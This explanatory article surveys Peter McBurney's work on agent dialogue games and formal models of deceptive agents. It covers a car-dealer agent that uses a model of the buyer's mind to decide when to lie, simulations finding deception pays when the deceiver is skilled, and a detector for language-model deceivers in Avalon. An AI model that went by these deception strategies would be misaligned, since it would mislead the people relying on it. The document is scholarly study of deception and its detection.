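# Peter McBurney on modelling deceptive AI agents in multi-agent systems

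## McBurney's earlier work on how software agents talk and argue

Peter McBurney is a professor of computer science at King's College London. He works on software agents, programs that pursue goals and act on their own, and especially on how they can exchange information, bargain and argue with one another. Since 2018 he has also published formal models of agents that deceive. *Publications of Peter McBurney* lists most of these as joint work with Stefan Sarkadi, his former doctoral student, and Simon Parsons, a collaborator since about 2000. The deception models grew out of nearly two decades of research on rules for conversation between machines. Those rules could hold an agent to its public statements but could not constrain what it privately believed.

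McBurney received his doctorate from the University of Liverpool in 2002 with a thesis titled *Rational Interaction*. According to King's College London's page *Professor Peter McBurney*, he is a former head of the Department of Informatics and joint editor in chief of the *Knowledge Engineering Review*, and his interests are argumentation, autonomous agents, agent communications, cyber-security and decision theory. He also founded a tournament in market design and ran it from 2007 to 2009. His publications on the field itself, listed in dblp's bibliography *Peter McBurney*, include an introduction to a 2007 journal issue on the technical forums of AgentLink III, a European network for agent research, and a 2008 paper with Michael Luck and others on how agent technologies spread.

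### Agents, beliefs and speech acts

Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of an agent. In *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2002 survey written for philosophers, McBurney and Parsons use Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's definition. An agent sits in some environment, makes its own decisions, reacts to events, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals and is aware of other agents. Two or more interacting agents make a multi-agent system. The survey's example is a network of water monitors, each responsible for flood control in one part of a region. A monitor can take local readings, exchange messages with its neighbours and open a dam sluice. It can take some actions alone, but others work only if several monitors act together, which requires them to talk to each other.

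Many designers build agents around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A water monitor built this way might believe that the river is rising, desire that the town downstream stay dry, and intend to open its sluice at noon. It might also keep track of a neighbouring agent whose sensor has failed and which still believes the river is low. It then has a theory of mind, a model of what another agent believes, wants and can infer. The monitor needs this model to work out that a warning is worth sending, but could also use it to work out which false message the neighbour is likely to accept.

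The warning is a speech act, an utterance that changes something in the world. The idea comes from the philosophers John Austin and John Searle. The change can be public, as with a declaration of war, or it can be in people's beliefs, as when they are told a fact they did not know. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, compare "I command you to wash the car" with "I promise you to wash the car". The grammar is identical, but the command commits the hearer to washing the car, while the promise commits the speaker. The speaker can revoke the command, but only the hearer can release the speaker from the promise. A language for machines has to make such differences explicit.

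### Conversation as a game with rules

Around 2000, designers who wanted agents to talk had two main options, auctions and general-purpose message languages, and McBurney and Parsons saw shortcomings in both. Auctions use simple messages and are mathematically tractable, but bidders cannot give reasons for their bids. General-purpose languages restrict agents far less. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents developed the best known of these, FIPA ACL, in an attempt to set an industry standard. It has 22 types of message, which can carry any content, and with so many choices at each turn, the number of possible conversations grows very quickly.

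Their compromise was the dialogue game, in which each move is an utterance and a set of rules fixes who may say what, and when. Philosophers have studied such games since Aristotle, in modern times mostly to analyse fallacies. They are not games in the economist's sense, since nobody assigns payoffs and often nobody wins. McBurney and Parsons (2002), in *Games That Agents Play*, set out a formal framework for dialogues of this kind between agents. It has five kinds of rule:

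- Commencement rules fix the circumstances in which a dialogue begins.
- Locution rules list the permitted utterances, typically ones for asserting, questioning, contesting and justifying a statement.
- Combination rules settle when an utterance is allowed, forbidden or compulsory. They may, for instance, bar an agent from asserting *p* and later not-*p* unless it has withdrawn *p* in between.
- Commitment rules settle what an utterance binds the speaker to. Each participant has a public record of its commitments, its commitment store.
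- Termination rules fix when the dialogue ends.

By 2009 they had added rules for the order of speakers and for commitments that clash.

To distinguish the purposes of agents' dialogues, McBurney and Parsons relied on a classification of human dialogues by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. In information-seeking, one party asks a question that another is supposed to be able to answer. In an inquiry, nobody knows the answer and everyone looks for it. Persuasion aims to get another party to accept a claim, negotiation divides a scarce resource, and deliberation settles what to do. In the sixth type, eristic dialogue, the parties quarrel as a substitute for physical fighting.

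Real conversations mix these types of dialogue. A car buyer asks what is on the lot, listens to a pitch about why child locks matter, and then haggles. The framework therefore allows dialogues to repeat, follow one another, run side by side, or nest, so that a persuasion dialogue can take place inside a negotiation. If an agent concedes something in the inner dialogue that conflicts with what it said in the outer one, the designer has to decide which commitment takes priority.

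McBurney and Parsons hold that only the participants in a dialogue have goals, whereas Walton and Krabbe write of the goal of the dialogue itself. An agent may enter a negotiation to reach a deal, but it may also want to delay or prevent one, collect information, or send a signal to a third party, and it may hide any of these aims from the other side. McBurney and Parsons make the point mainly to clarify terminology, but it matters for deception because it allows for an agent whose reasons for talking differ from the ones it shows.

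### Buying a car

McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues (2003), in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations*, designed a dialogue game in which one program shops for a consumer and other programs sell. In their running example, the consumer is buying a car, and each car on offer is represented as a list of attributes and values. A red Mazda MX3 with a top speed of 140 miles an hour and a price of $20,000 becomes (00MX3, colour, red, top speed, 140, price, 20000).

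The buyer's reasoning comes from marketing research. The buying agent first applies thresholds that no other merit can offset, just as most people would refuse to fly with an unsafe airline at any discount. The cars that meet these thresholds form its "consideration set". Within that set, the agent trades attributes against each other, such as comfort for a lower price, and picks the car with the highest total utility. The other agents see only the buyer's utterances, not this reasoning. A buyer can use eight of the protocol's eleven types of utterance; "agree to sell" is one of the three it can't use.

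McBurney and colleagues work through an exchange of fifteen utterances between one buyer and two sellers. They leave the product unnamed, so this summary uses cars as an example. The buyer opens a dialogue about motor vehicles and both sellers enter. The buyer asks what they have within its budget. The first seller lists three cars and the second lists two. The buyer refuses all five, and the second seller offers two more. The buyer, having ranked the original five, then announces that it prefers one car from each seller to the remaining three. This lets the second seller offer a copy of the rival's favoured car, together with a new option. The buyer agrees to buy the new one, and the second seller agrees to sell it. All three agents withdraw and the dialogue closes.

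Only two of the fifteen utterances, "agree to buy" and "agree to sell", bind anybody to a sale. Each puts an entry in the speaker's commitment store, and once the buyer has agreed to buy and the seller has then agreed to sell, neither can back out. When a seller says only that it is willing to sell a car, the offer goes into an information store, and the seller can drop it by never following it up. Under the combination rules, a buyer can agree to buy only a car that the seller is already offering it, and a seller that has agreed to a sale cannot then refuse it.

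McBurney and colleagues also proved that agents with suitable decision routines can conduct such dialogues with no human involved. They showed that each type of utterance has a routine that triggers it, and that every routine eventually triggers an utterance. Silence counts as an utterance, so the theorem does not guarantee that a dialogue will end in a purchase. In 2002, McBurney and Parsons reported that nobody had proved as much for any other dialogue-game protocol.

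### What the rules cannot check

McBurney and colleagues defined the protocol purely by its syntax, that is, by which utterances may follow which, so that anyone who reads the transcript of the car sale can check whether the agents kept to the rules. They avoided rules about an agent's state of mind because nobody can conclusively verify that an agent is following one, since a sufficiently clever agent can fake whatever state the rule requires.

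A weakness of this approach is that a seller can misdescribe a car without breaking any rule. Suppose the selling agent believes that the Mazda can do only 110 miles an hour but lists it at 140. The false figure goes into the information store like a true one. A game with a rule against self-contradiction would catch the seller if it later gave the figure as 110, but if it kept to 140, the record would be consistent. Charles Hamblin, the philosopher who introduced commitment stores, recognised this in 1970, and McBurney and Parsons quote his description of the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs" that may differ from the speaker's real ones.

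FIPA's designers tried to require agents to be sincere. Under their definition, agent A may send agent B an "inform" message with content *p* only if A believes *p*, intends B to believe *p*, and believes that B has no belief yet about whether *p* is true. The first condition forbids lying. Enforcing it would require inspecting A's internal state or program code, which McBurney and Parsons doubt is possible even in principle. They add in a footnote, without explanation, that enforced sincerity is "not necessarily desirable".

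Their own rule for assertions drops the condition. It belongs to Fatio, a set of five utterances for arguing that they designed as an extension of FIPA's language. Before agent *i* asserts a statement φ, the following must hold for every other agent *j*:

$$D_i B_j B_i \varphi$$

Here *D* stands for "desires that" and *B* for "believes that", so agent *i* desires that *j* believe that *i* believes φ. The condition doesn't require *i* to believe φ, so a liar can meet it as easily as an honest speaker. By asserting φ, the agent takes on an obligation to argue for it if another agent questions or challenges it. This obligation burdens a careless liar more than one with plenty of arguments. The formula also involves a little theory of mind, because *i*'s desire is about what *j* believes about *i*'s beliefs.

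In some rival designs of the time, agents declared their beliefs and intentions publicly, and the designers acknowledged that an agent could use these declarations to misrepresent itself. McBurney and colleagues pointed out that their protocol avoids this problem because it requires no such declarations. But this only stops an agent from misrepresenting its own beliefs and intentions, and the buyer still has to take the seller's word for the top speed. In 2003 McBurney and colleagues assumed that agents accept one another's statements at face value, and left inferring the underlying beliefs to future work.

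### Estimating what the other side knows

Agents can make some inferences about one another even when nobody lies. Each seller in the 2003 protocol has a floor price for every car and never reveals it, but other agents can infer something about that price when the seller refuses to sell at a given price. They can also learn from silences. Katia Sycara, who had built a system for labour negotiations, argued that effective negotiators must model and reason about one another's beliefs. McBurney and colleagues replied that a purchase is more structured, and that each agent can simply assume the others are trying to maximise their own utility. The reply is reasonable for haggling over price, but much weaker where the facts about the car are in doubt, because a seller that maximises its own utility may have good reason to lie about them.

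McBurney's later papers moved closer to Sycara's position. From 2010, dblp lists several papers he wrote with Parsons, Elizabeth Sklar and others on using argumentation to reason about whom to trust. In 2013 Christos Hadjinikolis, Yiannis Siantos, Sanjay Modgil, Elizabeth Black and McBurney published *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*. An opponent model is an agent's estimate of what the other party believes and could say in reply. An agent can build one from past dialogues, since an opponent that uses one argument has probably also come across the arguments that usually go with it.

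Black, Brandão and colleagues (2022) explain how agents use such estimates in *Reasoning and interaction for social artificial intelligence*, a survey of research at King's. An agent that wants a dialogue to end a particular way has to choose which arguments to put forward, and the right choice typically depends on what it thinks is in the other party's mind. Finding a good strategy is hard enough that Black's group treats it as an optimisation problem and uses automated planners or evolutionary search. The agent need not say anything false. An agent selling a car, for example, can argue from the low mileage and leave out the rust if it thinks the buyer knows nothing about rust.

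In the same survey, Black and colleagues describe McBurney's own programme. Most messages between computers today are simple requests for digital objects and replies to them, and he wants languages in which machines can also make promises, requests and commands. One of the survey's examples is research on what deception is, how an engineer could build a machine that deceives, and how other machines could recognise and counter it. The main methods are computer simulation and nested theories of mind, in which one agent models another agent's model of a third party or of itself. The first detailed model, in 2019, was again of the used-car trade, with a dealer who lies.

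## An agent that deceives by modelling its target's beliefs, 2018–2019

The dishonest car dealer comes from the doctoral work of Stefan Sarkadi, McBurney's student at King's, whose thesis is titled *Deception*. Sarkadi dates it to 2020, although HIDE Lab, the research group he now leads, lists it under 2021. He had studied philosophy and cognitive science before computing. During the doctorate he also belonged to a cyber-security group in King's Department of War Studies, according to REPHRAIN's *Stefan Sarkadi* (2023), a profile from a British research project on online harms. King's College London's page *Stefan Sarkadi* describes the thesis as the first full computational treatment of deceptive machines. That slightly overstates its novelty, since Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada had been formalising lies, bullshit and deception since about 2010. Its newer contribution was to combine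 theory of mind with two theories from communication research and to program the result.

In *Deception*, a two-page 2018 plan for the project, Sarkadi argued that researchers have to look at what a deceiver believes and wants, because behaviour can be staged. Suppose you like coffee and hate tea, but you drink tea in front of a friend every day so that the friend will think you like it. Everything the friend sees supports the wrong conclusion, and seeing more will only make the friend surer. Sarkadi therefore chose BDI agents, whose intentions a researcher can read directly. He also noted that a deceiver can mislead with a true statement if the listener takes the speaker for a liar.

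### Three kinds of dishonesty, and a story

In July 2018 Alison Panisson, Sarkadi, McBurney, Parsons and Rafael Bordini presented *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, in which a car-dealing agent can be dishonest in three ways. When a buyer asks whether a car is safe, the dealer lies if it answers yes while believing the answer is no, and bullshits if it answers yes without knowing either way. It can do both without considering what the buyer believes. To deceive, however, it needs a theory of mind, because it has to work out which statement will lead this particular buyer to the intended false belief, for instance that the car is worth buying.

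The 2018 dealer is completely certain of what the buyer believes, and it does not simulate the buyer's reasoning to find the best thing to say. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) pointed this out in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, where they set out to add both uncertainty about the buyer's beliefs and simulation of its reasoning.

*Deceptive Storytelling in Artificial Dialogue Games* came between the two. Sarkadi, McBurney and Parsons presented it at a Stanford symposium in March 2019, according to Sarkadi's list, *Publications*. Its deceiver must get a whole story accepted, like a suspect under questioning. Both sides build arguments on a pattern from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a claim rests on evidence and on a general rule with its own backing. Each side also keeps a model of the arguments, attacks and backings the other knows. The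 questioner can therefore probe the story and may catch the deceiver. The car-sale model has no such detection, but it represents uncertainty and has working code, both of which the storytelling model lacks.

### When a conversation can be deceptive

Sarkadi and his five co-authors, McBurney among them, call the deceiver Donald and the questioner Ivan. They define deception as Donald's intention to give Ivan a belief that Donald itself considers false, in order to reach some further goal. Three preconditions must hold:

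- Ivan lacks some piece of knowledge and is aware of lacking it. The condition mainly gives Ivan a reason to ask. Sarkadi and colleagues treat it as weak, because Donald could also volunteer a fact that Ivan had never thought of asking about.
- Ivan is not yet aware of the conclusion that Donald wants it to reach. If Ivan already had a view, it would have to weigh one belief against another and Donald would have to predict the result, which the model leaves out.
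- Donald has a theory of mind of Ivan. Without one, Donald could not know what Ivan would infer from an answer, and a false belief on Ivan's part would be an accident.

The model draws on two theories of human deception. Information Manipulation Theory 2, which Steven McCornack and colleagues published in 2014, explains how speakers deceive by manipulating information. A speaker picks out a part that is enough to convey the whole (*pars pro toto*), and a listener reconstructs the whole from that part (*totum ex parte*). In the model, Donald states one fact and leaves Ivan to draw the conclusion. Under Interpersonal Deception Theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon published in 1996, whether deceivers succeed or get caught depends on the listener's trust, both parties' communicative skill, and cognitive load. An overloaded deceiver tends to leak information. The model includes trust and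 skill but does not yet include cognitive load.

### How Donald chooses an answer

Donald and Ivan both believe that a safe car is one to buy. Donald believes that a certain BMW is unsafe and not worth buying, but wants Ivan to conclude that it should buy it. Ivan does not know whether the BMW is safe, thinks that Donald does, and asks. Donald then works backwards from the result it wants:

1. It supposes that it answers "not safe" and that Ivan believes this. Nothing in Donald's model of Ivan leads from there to a purchase, so the answer fails.
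2. It supposes that it answers "safe" and that Ivan believes this. Ivan's own rule about safe cars now yields "buy", which is what Donald wants.
3. It estimates the chance that the second answer will work.
4. If the estimate reaches Donald's threshold, it says "safe". Otherwise it tells the truth.

For the estimate θ, Donald multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$P(\theta) = P(\alpha) \times P(\beta) \times P(\gamma)$$

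α is Ivan's trust in Donald's answer, β is Donald's skill at reading that trust, and γ is Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues describe these quantities as conditional probabilities, but simply multiply them in their calculations. As a result, a Donald with poor skill always underrates Ivan's trust, which oddly makes it more honest. Donald's skill also has no effect on whether Ivan believes the answer.

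Each agent has one of two profiles. A reckless Donald attempts deception if the estimate is at least 0.25, a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, a sceptical one only if its trust is at least 0.75. When its trust is below the threshold, Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald said.

Sarkadi and colleagues programmed all this in Jason, a language for BDI agents. Jason labels every belief with its source, so `safe(car1)[source(seller)]` means the belief came from the seller. Sarkadi and colleagues added expressions for beliefs about beliefs. Donald uses `believes(ivan, inference(buy, safe))` to record that Ivan would infer "buy" from "safe", and a general rule lets Donald derive that Ivan will believe "buy" once Ivan believes "safe". In the conversation, two more rules cover Donald's deceptive or truthful reply, and another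 two cover whether Ivan stores the answer or its negation.

### Two conversations about a BMW

In the first run, Donald is cautious, Ivan is sceptical, trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8. The propositions in this run are abstract; the BMW comes from the other run. Donald finds that "safe" would produce the sale, then computes 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Because this is far below 0.75, Donald gives up on deceiving Ivan and says truthfully that the BMW is not safe, expecting to lose the sale. Ivan's trust of 0.4 is also below 0.75, so Ivan takes the answer for a lie, decides that the BMW must be safe, and concludes that it should buy the car, which gives Donald the sale.

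In the other run all three values are 0.8, Donald is reckless and Ivan is again sceptical. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 0.51, which is high enough for a reckless deceiver to lie, so Donald says the BMW is safe. Ivan's trust of 0.8 passes even a sceptic's threshold, so Ivan believes the lie and concludes that it should buy. A cautious Donald would have told the truth at these values, and Ivan would have believed it. If the three values were equal, each would have to be about 0.91 for a cautious Donald to lie.

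Sarkadi and colleagues worked through every combination of profiles and value ranges. Leaving out the combinations that cannot occur, the cases in which something goes wrong for one side or the other are these:

| Donald | Ivan | A true answer misleads Ivan when | A lie fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | trust is below 0.75 | never |
| Cautious | Credulous | trust is below 0.25 | never |
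| Reckless | Sceptical | trust is below 0.75 and the estimate is below 0.25 | trust is below 0.75 and the estimate is at least 0.25 |
| Reckless | Credulous | trust is below 0.25 | never |

Lies almost never fail in this model. The estimate Donald uses to decide whether to lie is Ivan's trust multiplied by two numbers no greater than 1, so it can't exceed Ivan's trust. Whenever the estimate is high enough for a cautious Donald to lie, Ivan's trust is high enough that even a sceptical Ivan will believe him. A lie can fail only when Donald is reckless and Ivan is sceptical.

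The consequences are odd. In the first run, the estimate of 0.26 is just above the reckless threshold, so a reckless Donald would have lied. The sceptical Ivan would have disbelieved the lie and so learned the truth about the BMW.

### Unintended deception

Sarkadi and colleagues call the outcome of the first run unintended deception and regard it as their most important result. They conclude that sceptical agents are prone to deceive themselves and may reward deceivers for no effort. They warn designers that sceptical attitudes can do harm wherever agents must cooperate or reach agreements.

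The result depends heavily on the rule that makes Ivan believe the opposite of an answer it distrusts. If a distrusted answer instead left Ivan as ignorant as before, every case in the table's third column would disappear, because Ivan would never come to believe that the BMW is safe. Ivan would also stay ignorant after a failed lie, so it would lose the chance to learn the truth from a liar, but distrust alone could no longer give it a false belief. The change would have been easy to make, since the Jason program already has an expression for ignorance about a proposition.

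The sceptical Ivan believes the opposite of what it is told whenever its trust is below 0.75. This can be reasonable when a dealer nearly always lies and the question has only two possible answers. But if trust is the probability that the answer is true, an Ivan with trust of 0.7 rejects a statement it considers 70% likely and adopts one it considers 30% likely, which is stranger than scepticism. The rule also works only for yes-or-no questions, because an Ivan that disbelieves a stated top speed of 140 miles an hour learns only that the speed is something else.

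Scepticism is not strictly necessary either. A credulous Ivan with trust below 0.25 disbelieves a true answer in the same way, as the table shows. The reversal causes the mistake, and scepticism makes it more frequent by widening the range of trust levels at which Ivan distrusts the answer.

The name "unintended deception" fits poorly with the rest of the paper. The paper's definition of deception starts with Donald's intention, but it defines *successful* deception only by the outcome, in which Ivan ends up with a belief that Donald wanted it to have and thinks false. The first run produces that outcome without the intention, since Donald had decided against deceiving and so told the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues themselves argue, when defending the need for a theory of mind, that a false belief which does not result from deceptive reasoning "cannot be called deception". "Accidental misleading"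 would be a better name. The case is still worth including in a model because it separates a seller's responsibility for what it tried to do from its responsibility for what happened.

Donald could produce the same outcome on purpose if its simulation used its own estimate of Ivan's trust. In the first run Donald puts that trust at only 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8), yet the simulation assumes that Ivan will believe whatever Donald says. With the estimate included, Donald would find that "not safe" worked better as a sales pitch. This is the truthful deception that Sarkadi had described in 2018. Sarkadi and colleagues say that to plan it, an agent would need a higher order of theory of mind, including a model of what Ivan thinks of Donald, and they left that for future work.

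All these outcomes follow from the model's rules, not from observations of people or deployed software. Sarkadi and colleagues set the thresholds themselves and assign trust, skill and confidence by hand, referring readers elsewhere for ways to compute them. The model shows that agents built like this Ivan will sometimes fall for the truth, but not how common such agents are.

### Whether deception needs a theory of mind

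The third precondition makes a theory of mind part of what deception is. The argument is that Donald can't reason its way to a deceptive answer without knowing what Ivan knows and how Ivan thinks. This is convincing for agents that reason, but less so for agents that learn. A selling program trained on its sales figures might learn that calling a car "safe" helps sell it, and say so of every car, without representing any buyer's beliefs.

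Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London wanted a definition that would cover such agents. Their early attempt, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), avoided referring to beliefs or intentions because attributing these to machines is contentious. Its definition was broad enough to count an AI as having an incentive to deceive even where misleading a human was a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions.

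A year later, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) reintroduced belief and intention but defined both by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been guaranteed. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the statement, the statement is false, and S does not believe it.

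Their main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can defend or retreat. A weak defender prefers to retreat, which is worth 1 point to it, but not being attacked is worth 2. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. In one equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the defender is weak, the opponent acts as it would if it knew the defender was strong, so it has a false belief that the defender is strong. The defender defends in order to prevent an attack, since it could have retreated honestly if the opponent never attacked. Its choice does not depend on whether it is strong, so by this definition it does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, and they can be checked without examining either player's internal workings.

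Ward and colleagues list the 2019 model among earlier approaches that they consider too limited for learning agents in general. Their account of deception also excludes a kind of accident that the 2019 model includes. In one of their examples, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiver forms a false belief. They say this is not deception, because the sender did not intend the false belief. By that standard, the cautious Donald who tells the truth about the BMW is not deceiving anyone either.

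Their method also partly answers Sarkadi's objection about the tea. It depends on both what you drank and what you would have drunk if your friend had already been convinced. If you would have switched to coffee, you drank the tea to convince your friend. But an observer often can't find out what you would have done, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

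### Applying the two approaches to language models

Unlike Donald, most of today's agents run on large language models and have no list of beliefs and desires that a researcher can read. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless built a detector on much the same theory. They used Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority sabotages the group's missions while the others try to identify it. Each of their 250 games has three Good players and two Evil ones. Language models wrote the dialogue, with instructions to use particular tactics from a list of 37, such as half-truths, hard lying and truthful misdirection. The list draws on Information Manipulation Theory 2 and Interpersonal Deception Theory.

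One Good player acted as investigator. Another language model, which was not told the roles, wrote out the investigator's reasoning, including what each player probably believed and, for strong suspects, what they wanted the investigator to believe. The Ivan of 2019 had a simpler theory of mind, in that it believed Donald knew the answer but could not simulate his reasoning. In 93.2% of games, the model had identified both Evil players by the end. Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this material. In 25 games held back from training, their best detector outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between humans, every trained version did better than the untrained model.

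So nested models of other minds can help detect deceivers, at least in a game. But Saad and colleagues can score the detector only because they assigned the roles and know who was Evil. They have no comparable check on finer attributions, such as that a player expected ambiguity to delay an accusation, because the player's lines came from a model instructed to use a tactic. An Evil player may also let a mission succeed to keep its cover, and its move in that round is identical to a Good player's.

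The 2019 model describes what a plan to deceive would consist of, so it indicates what to look for in the written reasoning or stored notes of a language model that sells cars. It offers no way to confirm that such text reflects how the agent reached its answer. The behavioural definition suggests an experiment instead, which is easier with software than with people because a tester can run the same conversation many times. The tester could tell the agent in some runs that the BMW is safe and in others that it is not. If the agent says "safe" every time, its answer does not depend on the facts. The tester could then tell the agent that the buyer has already signed. If the agent now says that the car is unsafe, it gave the earlier answer to get the signature.

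This would be good evidence of deception in the tested situations, whether or not the model has a theory of mind. It would not capture the distinction between lying and bullshitting that Panisson, Sarkadi, McBurney and their colleagues drew in 2018. A dealer that knows the car is unsafe is lying when it says "safe", and one that never considered the matter is bullshitting, but both may say "safe" in every run. The behavioural definition doesn't distinguish them because it requires only that the deceiver not believe its statement.

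## Deceivers in a population of agents, 2021

The car dealer in the 2019 work faced a single buyer. If its lies are profitable, other dealers may copy them, and buyers may start paying somebody to check the cars. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, simulated a population in which both can happen. They asked whether deception makes cooperation break down in societies that have institutions to regulate behaviour, and whether a society can reach cooperation while deceivers are present.

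In the paper's statement of contributions, Sarkadi and colleagues say that McBurney, Parsons and Iyad Rahwan "supervised the findings", and credit Sarkadi and Alex Rutherford with the model and the code. All five discussed the results and worked on the text. The question of central versus decentralised policing fits Rahwan's other research. *Promoting Co-operation*, a page on his website, lists the paper alongside work on how corruption can undermine central enforcement.

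Sarkadi and colleagues treat knowledge as a public good. Everyone benefits from accurate shared information, including people who add nothing to it, but an individual can gain by supplying false information. In their interpretation, a contributor truthfully shares what it knows, a defector shares nothing, and a deceiver shares falsehoods while posing as a contributor. They fear a "tragedy of the digital commons", Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi's 2004 term for the exploitation and pollution of shared information.

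### The game and its strategies

In a public goods game, players may pay into a pool, which is multiplied and divided equally among everyone who takes part. Suppose five agents can each pay in 1 unit and the multiplier is 3. If all five pay, each receives 3 and makes a profit of 2. If one keeps its unit and isn't punished, everyone receives 2.4, so the free-rider makes 2.4 while the four payers make only 1.4 each.

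The simulation has nine strategies:

- Loners stay out of the game and collect a fixed 0.3.
- Cooperators pay in, and also pay a tax that goes to the agents who do the policing.
- Defectors openly pay nothing.
- Deceivers pay nothing but pass for cooperators, so ordinary punishers leave them alone.
- Peer-punishers pay in, then pay again for each defector they punish.
- Pool-punishers pay in and also pay a fixed fee for punishing defectors, whether or not there are any.
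- Interrogators pay in, check cooperators and deceivers, and punish the deceivers they catch. They ignore defectors.
- Peer hybrids do the work of both an interrogator and a peer-punisher.
- Pool hybrids do the work of both an interrogator and a pool-punisher.

Loners allow cooperation to recover. Once free-riders have emptied the pool, agents earn more by staying out than by playing, and in a population of loners a few contributors can again earn more than 0.3.

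There are 100 agents, five of whom play at a time, and the multiplier is 3. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally switch at random. Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game with different sets of strategies, each under two conditions. Under strong social learning, an agent always copies the better earner, however small the difference, while under weak social learning it sometimes doesn't. Each run lasted 100,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs per condition. The first run began with 100 defectors, and each later run began with the final population of the previous one.

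### What it costs to deceive and to interrogate

A deceiver's cost is the sum of its cognitive load, the mental effort of keeping up a deception, and its leakage, the evidence it lets slip to interrogators:

$$c_{Dec} = (n_C + n_{Int} + n_{Dec} + n_P)(1-t)(1-k) + n_{Int}(1-k)\,\Gamma$$

Each *n* is the number of agents with a given strategy: cooperators, interrogators, deceivers and punishers. Communicative skill, *k*, is 0.5, and the punishment for deception, Γ, is 0.8. Trust, *t*, is the share of the population that does not openly defect. An interrogator pays for every agent it checks and for every deceiver it is likely to catch:

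$$c_{Int} = (1-k)\,c_\Gamma\, n_{Dec} + c_{interr}(n_C + n_{Dec})$$

An agent loses 0.5 from its payoff each time it punishes a deceiver or checks another agent. The model multiplies the total loss from each activity by 4/99, because an agent meets only four of the other 99 in any one game.

One example population has 50 cooperators, 20 deceivers, 10 interrogators, 10 defectors and 10 loners, with trust at 0.9. The deceiver's cognitive load is 80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4 and its leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, so its total cost is 8, or about 0.32 after scaling. The interrogator's cost is 5 for punishing deceivers plus 35 for checking 70 agents, a total of 40, or about 1.62 after scaling. Most of this comes from checking honest cooperators.

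The pool pays every participant about 1.99. A defector keeps all of it because nobody in this population punishes defectors. After costs, a deceiver keeps 1.67 and a cooperator 0.97. An interrogator ends up with −0.53, even with its share of the tax, and would do better as a loner. Agents copy whoever earns more, so interrogators stay rare. Adding more interrogators doesn't reduce the burden on each one, since every interrogator checks the same 70 agents.

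The trust formula counts deceivers as trustworthy because they look like cooperators, so only open defectors lower trust. In a population with no defectors and no interrogators, deception therefore carries no penalty.

### Results of the six games

The table shows the average share of agents in each group, in per cent. The remainder are loners.

| Game | Agents that police | Weak learning: cooperative / free-riding | Strong learning: cooperative / free-riding |
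|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deceivers) | Peer-punishers, pool-punishers | 99.8 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
| 2 | Peer-punishers, pool-punishers | 19.3 / 61.8 | 19.5 / 61.8 |
| 3 | Pool-punishers, interrogators | 18.7 / 59.2 | 18.7 / 59.4 |
| 4 | Peer-punishers, interrogators | 20.2 / 60.1 | 20.3 / 59.9 |
| 5 | Pool hybrids | 13.9 / 60.1 | 13.4 / 60.2 |
| 6 | Peer hybrids | 27.8 / 49.3 | 77.0 / 15.9 |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers take over almost the whole population, reaching 99.8% under weak learning. Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, independently found a similar result in a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where punishing overt free-riders removed them and kept cooperation high.

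Adding deceivers to the same game cuts peer-punishers to about 13% of the population. Open defectors benefit even more than deceivers, reaching 32% against 29%. Under the formulas, when everyone else is a peer-punisher, a deceiver keeps its contribution, faces no punishment and has no cognitive load, so it earns more than anyone else and others copy it. As the punishers disappear, open defection becomes safe again.

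A population of interrogators has the opposite weakness, because nobody in it punishes a defector. Neither specialist can keep free-riders out of a population alone, and the two kinds together did little better in games 3 and 4. Peer hybrids punish both kinds of free-rider. Under strong learning they averaged 74% of the population, but with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so cooperation was far from certain in any given run. Under weak learning, free-riders were still the most common.

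Deception wins again, even against peer hybrids, when communicative skill approaches its maximum. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that "deception is optimal if you are good at it". This follows from the cost formula, since both of its terms contain 1 − *k*, which is zero at full skill. A lone deceiver among 99 peer hybrids loses 3.2 × (1 − *k*), while a peer hybrid in that population loses a little over 1, counting its contribution. The deceiver therefore does better once its skill exceeds about 0.68, well below the maximum.

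### Why peer hybrids need strong learning

Sarkadi and colleagues take the difference between the two learning conditions to mean that agents must quickly learn to identify and punish deceivers. The published formulas suggest another explanation that has little to do with speed.

Suppose that 99 agents are peer hybrids and one is a plain cooperator. The cooperator pays its tax of 0.5, which is 0.0202 after scaling. Each hybrid pays the same amount to check the cooperator but gets back a 99th of the tax, which puts it ahead by about 0.0002. If a second cooperator appears, each hybrid has two agents to check, and the cooperators are ahead by about 0.02. The cooperators then spread, policing declines, and free-riders can invade.

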